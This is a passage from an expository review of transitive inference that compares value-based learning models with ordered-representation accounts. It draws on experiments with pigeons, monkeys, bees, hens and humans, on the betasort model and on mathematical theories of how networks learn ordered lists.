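In this example of the rule, every item starts at 0.50, and the rates are *u* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.20. To keep the example short, we assume the animal always picks the stronger item and guesses wrong on every tie. The rates, the order of trials and the wrong guesses are all illustrative.

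| Trial | Pair | Choice | Outcome | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | B, a guess | no food | B falls from 0.50 to 0.40 |
| 2 | B and C | C | no food | C falls from 0.50 to 0.40 |
| 3 | C and D | D | no food | D falls from 0.50 to 0.40 |
| 4 | A and B | A | food | A rises from 0.50 to 0.505 |
| 5 | B and C | C, a guess | no food | C falls from 0.40 to 0.32 |
| 6 | C and D | D | no food | D falls from 0.40 to 0.32 |
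| 7 | C and D | D, a guess | no food | D falls from 0.32 to 0.256 |

A's value is now 0.505, B's is 0.40, C's is 0.32 and D's is 0.256, so the animal would choose B over D. E's value is still 0.50 because E hasn't appeared yet. When E appears with D, the animal will wrongly pick E until E's value falls below D's.

The values spread out because a mistake on one pair leads to mistakes on the next. When B falls below A on the first trial, it also falls below C. The animal then picks C over B, gets no food, and repeats this mistake until C falls below B. By then C is also below D, so D has to fall too. Each item must fall further than the one above it before the mistakes stop.

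In the actual model, choices are partly random, so some mistakes continue throughout training. Wynne calls the result "protection from value loss". A is so strong that the animal seldom picks B instead, which spares B most of the unrewarded choices that would lower its value. B is weaker than A and protects C less well. B therefore benefits from being paired with A, even though no value passes between them.

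The order is not guaranteed, however. In the example, a missing reward counts for much more than a reward. Wynne's fit to the pigeon data also required this, with best values of 0.001 for *u* and 0.05 for *d*. If the two counted equally, easy wins over E could raise D's value above B's.

Wynne ran the model through the 27,000 pair presentations that von Fersen and colleagues had given their pigeons, and averaged 100 runs. The model reproduced the advantage of the end pairs, and the old bottom pair became the hardest when the list grew. But it did worse than the pigeons on all the interior test pairs and on the middle premise pairs of the seven-item list.

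### Training order and circular lists

The simulations so far mostly presented the pairs in random order. Steirn and colleagues instead taught their pigeons one pair at a time, either from the top of the list down or from the bottom up. The birds chose correctly between B and D about equally well after either order.

The Couvillon and Bitterman model can't do this. It chooses B after top-down training, for the reason just given, but performs at chance after bottom-up training. With the rates from the worked example, and ignoring the small gains from reward, one mistake takes E from 0.50 to 0.40, which puts it below D. D, C and B then each fall to 0.40 in turn after one mistake, leaving B and D equal and only A higher. Wynne tried a wide range of values for *u* and *d* but found none that produced a preference for B after bottom-up training. With Couvillon and Bitterman's adjusted choice rule,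 Wynne found no pair of rates that fitted both von Fersen's pigeons and the top-down group.

Value transfer also has trouble here. Vasconcelos points out that choosing B always brings food in the second stage of top-down training. If B then gains the full direct value of 1 on top of the 0.20 it received from A, its value exceeds A's. Continuing in this way puts the whole list in the wrong order, with D above B. The theory can avoid this by averaging each item's rewards over all of training, but that ignores the order in which the animal learned the pairs.

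Wynne's next model uses a rule from Rescorla and Wagner, whose theory of conditioning dates from 1972. In the earlier model each item's value changed independently. In this one, the item shares a limited amount of value with everything else that is present on every trial, such as the box and the features that all the pictures have in common. If *Z* is the value of this background and *β* is the learning rate, the rule becomes:

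- After food, the new value is *V* + *β*(1 − [*V* + *Z*]).
- After no food, the new value is *V* − *β*[*V* + *Z*].

The model now uses one learning rate for both outcomes, so it no longer has to give missing rewards more weight. Wynne fitted a rate of 0.20 to von Fersen's pigeons, and with that rate the model also predicted the preference for B in Steirn's birds after either order of training. This is better evidence than fitting the model to Steirn's results would have been, because Wynne did not change the parameters between experiments.

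Value transfer still fails on circular lists. After the seven-item experiment, von Fersen and colleagues taught their birds that the bottom item beats the top one, so that every item wins one pair and loses one. With a share of a fifth, value transfer gives every item a value of 0.625, so the birds should be unable to choose between them. The models of Wynne and of Couvillon and Bitterman make much the same prediction, because values cannot decrease at every step around a circle.

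One of the four pigeons stopped responding during this training. Two of the other three learned the premise pairs to above-chance levels, which should have been impossible. But they were at chance on the test pairs, choosing the item that the old order favoured 37.5% to 54.2% of the time. Von Fersen and colleagues suggested that these two birds had learned each pair by rote.

Wynne's last model includes a version of this idea. It treats "B when C is there" and "B when A is there" as separate configural cues, each with its own value. An animal with only these cues could learn any set of pairs, including a circular one, but would have no basis for choosing within a pair it had never seen. Wynne therefore kept the ordinary item values and added the configural values with a small weight, 0.10 in the main simulation. The model then scores above chance on the premise pairs of a circular set and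 at chance on its test pairs, as the two pigeons did. It also chooses B over D more than 70% of the time after either top-down or bottom-up training.

Siemann and Delius took a similar approach to explain why some people and a few animals learn all the premise pairs but show no preference between B and D. A model with one number per item can't behave like this, because any values that get the premise pairs right also rank B above D. Siemann and Delius started from a learning rule by Luce, in which a reward raises an item's value by a fixed percentage and the lack of a reward lowers it by a fixed percentage. As Vasconcelos explains, they then gave each item an ordinary value and a configural value for each pair it appears in. A parameter from 0 to 1 divides learning between the two kinds of value. At 0, the model learns the premise pairs perfectly but has no preference on test pairs. At 1,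 it is the same as Luce's model and always prefers B once it has learned the premise pairs. In between, it learns the premise pairs and prefers B to varying degrees.

The extra parameter makes the models more realistic but harder to refute, because success and failure on B against D can both fit the same theory, depending on the parameter's value. A result is therefore much stronger evidence if the researcher fixed the parameters beforehand. Vasconcelos reports one such test from 1997, in which Wynne used the parameters from von Fersen's pigeons to predict the choices of a new group. Both of Wynne's later models did well, and the simpler one, without configural cues, fitted slightly better overall.

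### A network that learns the pairs

In 2001, De Lillo and colleagues trained a small artificial neural network without programming it to keep a value for each item. They used backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the connections, adjusting each one to reduce the error. Training on the premise pairs was enough for the network to choose B over D. Allen reports that the network also did better on pairs with an end item and showed the distance effect, much like children and animals.

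De Lillo and colleagues acknowledged that their network didn't reproduce a difference between children and adults. Young children do equally well whether the training pairs come in order or at random, but random order makes the task much harder for adults. They also knew of no network that could handle pairs as well as the three-item trials on which McGonigle and Chalmers tested monkeys. They concluded that the five-item task might be a poor way to find differences in reasoning between species or age groups, and recommended changing the training or the structure of the task rather than testing more species on the same pairs.

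The network shows that correcting errors on neighbouring pairs is enough to produce the usual choices. This result does not show whether the network stored separate item values or an ordered representation, and later theory has examined which of these backpropagation tends to produce. The same question applies to language models, which also learn by backpropagation.

### Telling values from positions

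Wynne suggested that the idea of a mental line and models based on learned values might not be so different. Psychologists who believe that animals arrange items along a mental line seldom explain how the line forms or what happens when the list becomes a circle. Wynne's models specify both, and Wynne offered them as a possible account of the line itself, in which the values supply the order and the choice rule uses that order to select an item. This seems reasonable for an ordinary list, because sorting the items by value gives the right order, and items further apart tend to differ more in value, which produces the distance effect.

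Researchers can distinguish inference from learned values when training changes the items' values but not their order. *Pavlovian* training is useful for this because the experimenter decides when food arrives and the animal makes no choices, so it can't make the mistakes that spread the values apart.

*Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength* reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers held each bee in a small tube and presented five smells one at a time. Sugar came after the winning smell of each pair and before the losing smell. Smells B and D had equal numbers of both kinds of trial. In the final test, bees in all five groups of about 40 extended their tongues equally often to B and D. The most recent training on a smell also affected their responses, which suggests that they were following the smell's value rather than its rank.

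A value model would predict this result when there are no mistakes to separate B from D. But bees may be unable to learn the order under any conditions, since free-flying bees in an earlier experiment did make choices and still showed no preference for B. A stronger test needs animals that normally choose B, and a way to make D the more rewarded item without changing the order. Researchers have tried this with birds and monkeys by giving them many extra rewards for choosing D over E.

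## Animal experiments that set reward against list order

### Extra rewards for a low item

After enough extra rewards for choosing D over E, an animal that compares values should come to prefer D to B, but one that has learned the order should still choose B.

Lazareva and Wasserman taught pigeons a five-item list with equal practice on all four premise pairs, then gave them hundreds of extra trials on the pair D and E alone. According to *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017), these birds preferred B to D as consistently as birds without the extra trials. Lazareva and Wasserman also ran several associative models, including value transfer, through the same training. The extra trials left some models at chance on B against D and made others strongly prefer D at first.

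Camarena and colleagues describe a similar result in hooded crows, which still preferred B after extra trials had made D the more rewarded item. The preference was clearest in crows whose feedback also followed the order of the list, so those birds may have had information beyond the premises. The pigeon and crow results are good evidence that the birds weren't simply tallying rewards, and the pigeon results are also evidence against the particular models that Lazareva and Wasserman ran.

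It matters which pair the researcher overtrains. Camarena and colleagues overtrained C against D, and their pigeons also kept preferring B to D. But choosing D over C never brings food, so the extra training could only raise C's value and lower D's. A value account can therefore explain the preference for B over D, because D's value drops further below B's. It would also explain why the birds fell to chance on B against C, because C's value catches up with B's.

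Jensen and colleagues instead gave the extra trials at the start, to three rhesus macaques and 33 students. Each monkey completed between 20 and 76 sessions, each with seven new pictures. A session began with 40 trials of the bottom pair, F and G, in which choosing F brought water. The monkey then practised all the neighbouring pairs and every other pair that contained F or G, and finally saw all 21 pairs. The students did half as many trials in a single session.

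F was the only picture that had ever brought a reward, yet the monkeys chose it less than half the time when it first appeared with a new picture. The first time they saw E with F, for example, they picked E about 60% of the time. The students initially chose F about 80% of the time but had reversed this preference by the fourth such trial.

The monkeys can't have inferred that F ranked below E, because they had never seen E before. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the monkeys had learned from earlier sessions that pictures from the opening block rank low. This knowledge of how the experimenters build their sessions is a shortcut, since it gives the right answer without any premise about E. So the experiment rules out a simple preference for the most rewarded picture, but the monkeys weren't inferring the answer from the premises either.

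The extra rewards also mattered little for the pairs that required inference. By the final phase, the only pairs the monkeys hadn't practised came from the first five pictures, and none contained F. The monkeys showed a distance effect on these new pairs, even though they were still near chance on B against C, C against D and D against E. Stepwise derivation does not easily explain this result, because it needs reliable premises.

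### Smaller rewards for higher items

Another way to separate reward from order is to vary the size of the reward for each correct choice. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, taught four macaques lists of seven photographs, A to G, on a touchscreen. The higher photograph in a pair was always the correct choice, but a correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B earned two, and so on up to six for F. A wrong choice earned nothing. The monkeys practised the six neighbouring pairs for five to nine daily sessions of up to 600 trials, then had two or three sessions with all 21 pairs.

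The payment rule gives these averages for a monkey that chooses an item every time it appears:

| Item | Drops for a correct choice | Average per appearance in training | Average per appearance in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| D | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| F | 6 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| G | never correct | 0 | 0 |

During training, a monkey that picked the item with the higher average reward would be right only on F against G and would have to guess on A against B.

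Jensen and colleagues tested a value learner on the task using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward for each choice and updates the estimate after every outcome. With the settings that collected the most water, it scored slightly below chance. With settings fitted to the monkeys' choices, it learned slowly and often chose the item it valued less, which raised its score to somewhat above chance. No settings took it past 60%, even after almost 2,000 trials with all 21 pairs. The monkeys scored well above chance in testing, and did better on pairs that were further apart in the list.

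Reward still affected the monkeys. They tended to learn the reversed lists more slowly than lists where the rewards ran the other way, from six drops for A down to one for F, and they were less accurate in testing. Jensen and colleagues also used the errors in each session to estimate where the monkeys seemed to place each photograph on an internal scale. Early in training on the reversed lists, these estimates resembled the average rewards more than an evenly spaced order. By the third session the evenly spaced order fitted better, although A, which earned only one drop, remained out of place. Jensen and colleagues think that two systems work in parallel, one driven by reward and the other by a representation of the list.

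It is less clear whether the monkeys could already work out new pairs when testing began. The first time they saw each of the six interior pairs, they were close to chance on the reversed lists and clearly above it on the others, but these estimates are very uncertain because there were so few first trials. Jensen and colleagues also fitted learning curves to the later trials and projected them back to the start, which suggested better than chance performance on the reversed lists too. But the monkeys got feedback on every pair throughout testing, so their later accuracy isn't evidence that they could solve pairs they hadn't been taught.

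The experiment also doesn't obviously exclude a value learner that tracks only whether a choice is rewarded, not how much. Q-learning failed because it counts drops. A monkey that ignored the amount would find in testing that choosing A is always rewarded, choosing B is rewarded in five pairs out of six, C in four, and so on, which gives the correct order. However, these monkeys were thirsty and evidently did respond to the amounts. For A to keep a higher average value than B in testing, two drops would have to be worth less than 1.2 times as much to the monkey as one drop, which seems unlikely.

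Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the monkeys may instead have learned piecemeal rules, favouring large rewards in some cases and small ones in others. They doubt this because they would expect such rules to differ between monkeys, and the four monkeys performed very similarly.

### Joining two lists

List linking changes what the premises imply about two items without giving the animal any further experience of either. Treichler and Van Tilburg used it with monkeys in 1996, and *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes the procedure. The monkeys learn two separate lists, A to E and F to J, from neighbouring pairs. They then learn one more pair, in which E, the bottom item of the first list, beats F, the top item of the second. If they combine all the pairs, they have a single list of ten items.

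D against G is an especially useful test. D is fourth in the first list and G is second in the second list, and no premise connects them before the monkeys learn the linking pair. A monkey that compares values should choose G, because G gained value or protection from appearing beside F, which always won. A monkey that compares each item's place in its own list should also choose G, because second is higher than fourth.

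Once the monkeys learn that E beats F, the premises form a chain in which D beats E, E beats F and F beats G, so D is now the correct choice over G. The linking trials didn't include D or G, so neither item gained or lost any reward in them. If a monkey switches from G to D, it has changed its choice because of a premise about two other items.

Monkeys that hadn't learned the linking pair chose as if an item's rank carried over from one list to the other, which would favour G. Stromer's three participants behaved similarly when choosing between items from unrelated lists. Monkeys that had learned the linking pair chose as if the items formed one long list, which would favour D. This difference nearly meets the criterion that an inferred choice should change when the premises imply something different.

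Value transfer can produce the switch only in theory. With a transfer share of a fifth, G is worth 0.70 before linking and D is worth 0.628. If the monkey then practised all nine neighbouring pairs of the joined list equally, for long enough to replace the old values, D would end up ahead by only 0.003. That lead is too small to cause a noticeable preference, and a short period of linking trials wouldn't produce even that.

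In 2012, Gazes, Chee and Hampton linked two seven-item lists, A to G and H to N. In *Evolution of social cognition and the cognitive bases of transitive inference*, Paxton reports that monkeys joined two such lists into one list of 14 after learning a single linking pair, and argues that associative value alone can't explain this. Other researchers' attempt to fit an associative model to the 2012 data showed that this argument needs some care.

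### Fitting value models to monkeys

*Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys* (Lazareva, Paxton Gazes and colleagues, 2020) tested two models that had worked reasonably well for pigeons, one by Wynne and one by Siemann and Delius. For each of 12 monkeys, the researchers ran both models through the exact sequence of training trials the monkey had seen and chose the settings that best matched its accuracy at the end of training. They then used the resulting item values to predict the monkey's choices on the test pairs. The Siemann and Delius model usually fitted better, so they reported only its results.

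For ordinary seven-item lists, the model matched the monkeys' performance on the premise pairs but predicted below-chance accuracy on the interior pairs, where the monkeys were well above chance. The model also predicted a reversed distance effect, with accuracy falling as the items got further apart, while the monkeys' accuracy rose. This happened whether the monkeys had learned the pairs one at a time from the bottom of the list or all mixed together.

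When the model's values favour the wrong item, a choice rule more sensitive to small differences in value makes the error worse. Such a rule could have fixed the problem if the model had merely predicted weaker preferences than the monkeys showed. A likely reason for the failure is that these models rely on mistakes to spread the values apart. The monkeys learned quickly and, unlike many pigeons, didn't have to repeat a trial until they got it right, so they may have made too few mistakes to separate the values.

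On the linked lists, the model did well on pairs within the first list and, taken together, on pairs that crossed between lists, but it failed on pairs within the second list. Lazareva and colleagues had expected it to do well on pairs within either list and fail on the crossing pairs.

To match the monkeys' choice of G over H, the model had to give H a lower value than G. G was the bottom item of the first list and had never earned a reward before the linking trials, so its value was very low. This left almost no room below H for the values of the other six items in the second list. For one monkey that Lazareva and colleagues describe, the model's values for the second list rose from H to N, the reverse of the correct order. Many of these values were still lower than those in the first list, so the model often got the crossing pairs right.

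Correct choices on the crossing pairs are therefore weaker evidence against learned values than they seem. Before the test, the monkeys had also practised the linking pair together with the 12 older pairs until they scored above 80% on all of them, which gave the values some time to adjust. A value model has to make the right choices across the lists while preserving the order within each, which this model couldn't do.

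The failure of two models doesn't rule out every model, and a neural network can acquire through training whatever it needs to link lists. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes an artificial network that linked two four-item lists after ten trials on each list and four trials with the linking pair. Like monkeys, it was weakest on pairs next to the link, especially C against D.

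Paxton's results with monkeys are a more direct problem for value models. The measured associative values of the items didn't correspond to the monkeys' choices on test pairs.

### Using the order in a different task

An animal that has an ordered representation should be able to use it for more than choosing between two pictures. Jensen, Altschul and colleagues (2013) tested this with three monkeys in *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques*. In one task, five photographs appeared on a touchscreen at once, in different places on every trial, and the monkey had to touch them in a fixed order. It got a food pellet only after touching all five in that order.

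After four days of this, the researchers slotted four new photographs between the five familiar ones to make a nine-item list. The monkeys saw the photographs in pairs and now earned a pellet by choosing the one that came earlier in the list. On pairs of familiar photographs, they were close to their best accuracy from the first trial, and did better when the two were further apart in the list. On pairs of new photographs, they improved gradually.

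Learned reward values don't easily explain why the monkeys chose the earlier photographs. In the first task, each pellet came only after the monkey had touched all five photographs, so no photograph earned more food than another. If ordinary conditioning favoured any of them, it should have made the last one the most attractive, because the monkey touched it just before the food came.

This is good evidence for an ordered representation, but not for inference. The first task had taught the monkeys the complete order, so they didn't need to build it from separate premises and may have chosen the second photograph over the fourth from memory.

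In the reverse test, the monkeys learned a five-item list from pairs, and a day later had to touch the same five photographs in order. They learned the sequence about twice as fast as they learned sequences of new photographs. A value account explains this result well because the monkeys had practised all ten pairs. A had always been correct, B had been correct in three of its four pairs, and so on. A monkey could therefore produce the sequence by touching the photographs from most to least valuable.

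Jensen and colleagues concede that their model is close to an associative one in form. It gives each item a position on a line, with some uncertainty, and calling that position "associative strength" would change only the name. But they reject the usual account of how these values arise, in which an item gains strength only through its own contact with reward.

### Bees, hens and pigeons

Other species have done less well, though their failures are often as hard to interpret as the successes. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) trained five groups of bees, and none preferred B. Two groups learned the pairs in list order, two learned the pairs containing the end items partway through training, and the fifth had short blocks of all four pairs mixed together.

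The bees' responses to C depended on its most recent outcome. When C had last been the losing smell, bees in one of the groups responded to it less than to B or D. In the mixed group, where C had last been the winning smell, bees responded to it more.

But the experiment may not have been a fair test of whether bees can infer. The groups that learned the pairs in list order could tell the two smells of each pair apart just after training on it, but by the final test they responded about equally to B, C and D. If they no longer knew that B beats C or that C beats D, they had no premises to combine. Giurfa and colleagues suggest that limited memory may be the obstacle. The bees also had only 48 training trials, compared with thousands for many pigeons.

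Paper wasps, by contrast, preferred B in an earlier experiment, in which the wrong colour of each pair came with an electric shock. The wasps could move freely and avoid the shocks, so the researchers couldn't ensure that B and D had equal histories. Giurfa and colleagues held their bees in tubes to avoid this problem. The difference between bees and wasps could therefore be due to the method as much as the insects.

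Degrande, Amichaud and colleagues (2024), in *Transitive reasoning in the adult domestic hen in a six-term series task*, gave six hens a list of six coloured shapes, with a different order for each bird. Two hens never finished the training. The other four had 12 test sessions, each of which included the three interior pairs once, without reward:

| Hen | Correct in the first 12 interior trials | Correct in all 36 |
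|---|---|---|
| Dion | 12 | 94% |
| Starr | 7 | 83% |
| Octo | 7 | 81% |
| Daenerys | 10 | 72% |

All four did better than chance overall. Starr and Octo were near chance at first, but between them got 45 of their last 48 interior trials right. They got no rewards on those trials, so they can't have learned the answers that way. But most of each test session was further practice on the premise pairs, which may have helped them.

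Degrande and colleagues checked whether each hen could have succeeded by preferring the item that had earned food more reliably in her own training. That preference could explain Daenerys's choices but not those of the other three hens. The check covers only reward ratios, so it doesn't rule out the more elaborate value models. Of the three test pairs, the hens typically did best on B against E and worst on C against E, where only Dion was reliably above chance. Value transfer also predicts that C against E will be the hardest, and Degrande and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the hens arranged the items along a line.

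In *Individual differences could explain the failure in transitive inference formation in pigeons* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2023), the winning item brought food on only 80% of trials and the losing item on 20%. The items had the same order as in the usual task, but that order was harder to learn. As a group, the seven pigeons chose B over D 54% of the time, no better than chance, and they did no better after extra practice on C against D.

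The trouble seems to have begun with the pair C and D. The birds had just learned to avoid C when it appeared with B, and by the first test five of the seven still hadn't learned to choose it over D. Most of these five chose D almost every time. A bird that has learned that B beats C and D beats C has no basis for ranking B against D, so even a bird capable of inference would be expected to choose between them at chance. The two pigeons that had learned to choose C over D also came to prefer B to D, but only at the end of the first test session, and they lost the preference after the extra practice. During that practice, three of the other five chose C over D about 70% of the time, but as a group the five still chose between B and D at chance afterwards. The evidence for a link between performance on the two pairs is therefore weak.

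A plain value account doesn't fit these pigeons' choices either. Camarena and colleagues calculated how often each bird had chosen each item correctly and incorrectly. By this measure, B should have been stronger than D for all seven birds at the first test, but most showed no preference between the two.

### Differences within a species

A group average can hide differences in how individual animals solve the task. In 2015, Lazareva, Kandray and Acerbo repeated the extra training on D and E with pigeons. Some birds switched to D, as value learning predicts, while others kept choosing B. If equal numbers had done each, the average would have been near 50%, just as it would be if no bird had a preference.

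According to Drake University, where Lazareva works, damage to the hippocampus impaired the choice of B only in pigeons that weren't relying on reward values. This may help explain the dispute over whether the hippocampus is necessary. If animals and people can make the same choice with or without relying on reward values, experiments could disagree about whether the hippocampus matters, depending on which method most of their subjects used.

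This also limits what researchers can conclude about a species. One hen's success can show that hens are able to do something, but not that they usually do it. Lazareva and colleagues found that models of learned values fit pigeons better than monkeys, but the reason could be a difference between the species, the monkeys' faster learning, or the mix of individuals in each sample.

### Telling people that there is an order

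People, unlike pigeons, can be told that the items form a series, and telling them makes a large difference. Kumaran and Ludwig (2013), in *Transitivity performance, relational hierarchy knowledge and awareness*, showed 30 adults pairs of galaxies from an eight-item list. They asked half of them to choose the "correct" galaxy and the other half to choose the "older" one. The task was otherwise the same. The word "older" implies that the galaxies have an order without revealing it.

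| Measure | Asked for the "correct" galaxy | Asked for the "older" galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Premise pairs, last training block | 90% | 92% |
| Interior pairs, all test blocks | 63% | 77% |
| Interior pairs, last test block | 73% | 98% |
| Participants who could recall the whole order | 5 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

Both groups learned the premise pairs equally well, so the people who did worse on the interior pairs hadn't failed to learn the premises. Kumaran and Ludwig suggest that these people may have learned a separate answer for each pair, such as choosing A when it appears with B, and B when it appears with C. This is sensible if nothing suggests that the items form a series.

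Any model that keeps only one value per item can't easily explain why one word would improve performance on the interior pairs without changing it on the premise pairs. A model with configural cues could match both groups by giving those cues more weight in the group that did worse, but it would still need to explain why the word "correct" had that effect.

Earlier studies had given people more help. Greene and colleagues told some participants about the order, the number of items and how the pairs fitted together. Moses and colleagues had some participants first do the same task with playing cards, whose order they already knew. In both studies, the help improved performance on the premise pairs as well as the test pairs, so it was harder to tell whether people had become better at inference or just at the task.

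Kumaran and Ludwig also asked participants to put the galaxies in order at the end. People who made fewer mistakes had done better on the interior pairs, even among those who had been asked only for the "correct" galaxy. In that group, scores on a general questionnaire about awareness of the task had no such relationship with performance. Some earlier reports that people can choose B over D without knowing the order relied on questionnaires of this kind, so their participants may have known more than the questionnaires showed.

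## Ordered representations and how networks acquire them

Kumaran and Ludwig's participants did better on the interior pairs if they could put the galaxies in the right order, as expected if they were comparing positions on an internal scale. Psychologists had long described this scale only in words, although the value models they hoped to replace had equations, until Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) gave it a mathematical form, called betasort, in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance*.

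### Uncertain positions on a line

Betasort places each item on a line from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top) and keeps two numbers for it. *U* grows with evidence that the item belongs near the top, and *L* with evidence that it belongs near the bottom. The item's estimated position is *U*/(*U* + *L*), and the estimate becomes more certain as the two numbers grow. To choose between two items, the model draws a random position for each from its beta distribution of likely positions and picks the item with the higher draw.

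Feedback then changes the whole list:

- After a correct choice, every item keeps its position but the position becomes more certain. An item with *U* = 6 and *L* = 4 moves to 6.6 and 4.4, so its position is still 0.6.
- After a wrong choice, the item the model should have picked moves up and the item it did pick moves down. If it should have picked the item with 6 and 4, *U* becomes 7 and the position becomes 0.64.
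- Absent items also move after a wrong choice. If the model picks E over C, then A and B move up, F and G move down, and D, which lies between them, stays where it is and becomes more certain.

The model also forgets a little on every trial, and forgets faster when it has been making mistakes.

The distance effect arises because the likely positions of nearby items overlap a lot. A random draw therefore often puts B and C in the wrong order, but seldom B and F. The end items are easier because mistakes elsewhere in the list only push them outwards. A mistake on D and E pushes both A and C up, but a mistake on A and B pushes C down.

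Unlike a value model, betasort also treats the reward for correctly picking F over G as confirmation that F belongs near the bottom. In a simulation, 200 extra trials with F and G left the order intact, because the occasional wrong choice of G raised all the other items along with F. In a version that updated only the two items on the screen, F rose out of its place.

Jensen and colleagues compared the models with three macaques, which learned seven new pictures in each session. After 240 trials with neighbouring pairs, the monkeys were still close to chance on those without an end item, but they were above chance on the interior test pairs, and showed a distance effect from the first test trials. Betasort reproduced this pattern, though its accuracy differed significantly from the monkeys' on five of the 21 pairs. When testing began, the version without updates to absent items was below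 60% on the interior pairs, and Q-learning was at exactly 50%. Betasort also fitted the data from 19 students best, but it underestimated how well they learned the neighbouring pairs, probably because people memorise some pairs.

These results are less decisive than they look. Q-learning is a weak baseline, since Wynne's models can separate B from D and this version of Q-learning can't. The monkeys also had more than six months of practice on similar lists, so they may already have learned to treat new pictures as a series. Jensen and colleagues claim only that animals seem to represent items' positions and to update them even for items that aren't present, not that animals use betasort itself.

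Betasort may not need all of its parts either. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes simpler models that give each item one score, like a chess rating, and can also sort a list. Their main weakness is treating every score as equally certain. If an animal has practised A, C, D, E and F for weeks and then meets B, its estimate of B's position should be much less certain than the others, and a single score can't represent this.

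A larger gap is that betasort doesn't explain how an animal or a network could acquire an internal line, only how an animal that already has one could use it. The line is built into the model's rules, which move A and B up together after a mistake lower down.

### What the distance effect can show

Jensen and colleagues consider the distance effect on interior pairs the strongest evidence for an ordered representation, provided that it appears as soon as testing begins. If it appears later, feedback on the new pairs might have produced it. *Cognitive mechanisms of transitive inference* reaches a similar conclusion from people's response times. Participants learned neighbouring pairs, then judged new pairs without feedback. They answered faster when more items lay between the two members of a pair, whereas they should have taken longer if they were linking one premise to the next.

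This is reasonable evidence against stepwise derivation, but it does not distinguish positions from learned values. Suppose a system keeps one number for each item, whatever that number represents, and gets every premise pair right. The numbers must then fall in order from B to E, so the gap between B and E is larger than the gap between B and C or between B and D. If larger gaps produce fewer mistakes, the distance effect follows.

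Methods even simpler than De Lillo's network also produce the effect. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) uses least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to data, to predict the correct choice from the items shown. The method does not explicitly assume that the items have an order, but it chooses correctly on new pairs and does better when the two items are further apart in the order.

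The size of the effect can still rule out particular models. In the worked example of value transfer, B's lead was 0.072 over D and 0.075 over F, a difference too small to explain a clear rise in accuracy.

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence. According to *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, experiments have found two kinds of neurons that carry information about rank. Some fire at a rate that indicates an item's rank, while others fire only for one rank and those next to it. The first kind could just as well be tracking the item's value. Value is a less natural explanation for neurons that respond most to a middle rank, though a neuron could in principle respond most to a middle value.

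### How small scores put a list in order

In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) asked which ordinary learning systems learn an ordered list from neighbouring pairs alone. In the simplest case, the system gives each item a score and subtracts the second item's score from the first's. Training pushes the difference towards +1 if the first item ranks higher and −1 if it ranks lower.

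With three items, the premises require that A − B = 1 and B − C = 1. Adding the two equations gives A − C = 2, so the system chooses A over C without any training on that pair. Many sets of scores satisfy the premises, such as 2, 1 and 0 or 102, 101 and 100. If the system also minimizes the sum of the squared scores, it settles on 1, 0 and −1. With four items, the scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

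The preference for small scores can arise without anyone adding it deliberately. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In a simple system that starts with all weights at zero, gradient descent arrives at the smallest weights that fit the training data.

In this simple case, any set of scores that gets the premises right puts the items in order, so the order comes from the format rather than from the scores being small. But networks rarely keep two items completely separate. Some internal units respond to a particular combination, such as B with C. Like Wynne's configural cues, these units don't help on their own with a new pair.

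Lippl and colleagues found that one number, the conjunctivity factor *α*, determines how a system with fixed internal units handles the task. It is 0 if the system codes the two items separately and 1 if it codes only whole pairs. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, give typical values between 0 and 0.3 for networks with one hidden layer. The system's output for a pair is now

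score of first item − score of second item + pair code

and training finds the scores and pair codes that fit the premises at the lowest cost:

cost = 2/(1 − *α*) × sum of squared scores + 1/*α* × sum of squared pair codes

To work this out for three items, let the scores be *x* for A, 0 for B and −*x* for C. The scores contribute *x* to each premise pair, so each pair code has to supply the remaining 1 − *x*. The cost is then

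4*x*²/(1 − *α*) + 2(1 − *x*)²/*α*

which is lowest when *x* = (1 − *α*)/(1 + *α*). The system has no reason to create a pair code for A and C, because it never trained on them together. A's lead over C is therefore 2*x*, which is 1.33 when *α* is 0.2 and zero only when *α* is 1.

Two contributions of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single contribution of 1, so the solution with the smallest sum of squares always splits the contribution between the scores and the pair codes. The scores' share puts the items in order.

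The same calculation for five items gives a lead for B over D:

| *α* | A | B | C | D | E | Lead of B over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.91 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.36 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *α* is 0.2, the gaps are wider at the ends of the list than in the middle, so A leads C by 0.91 and B leads D by 0.73. Animals and people also do better on pairs that include an end item. The premise pairs still have a lead of 1 because their pair codes make up the difference. This may be why some people do better on pairs they have practised than on pairs such as B and D.

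Such a system would also pass the test of extra rewards for D over E. Once D leads E by the required amount, there is no error left to correct, so hundreds more correct trials change nothing. A model that raises D's value after every reward would keep raising it throughout those trials.

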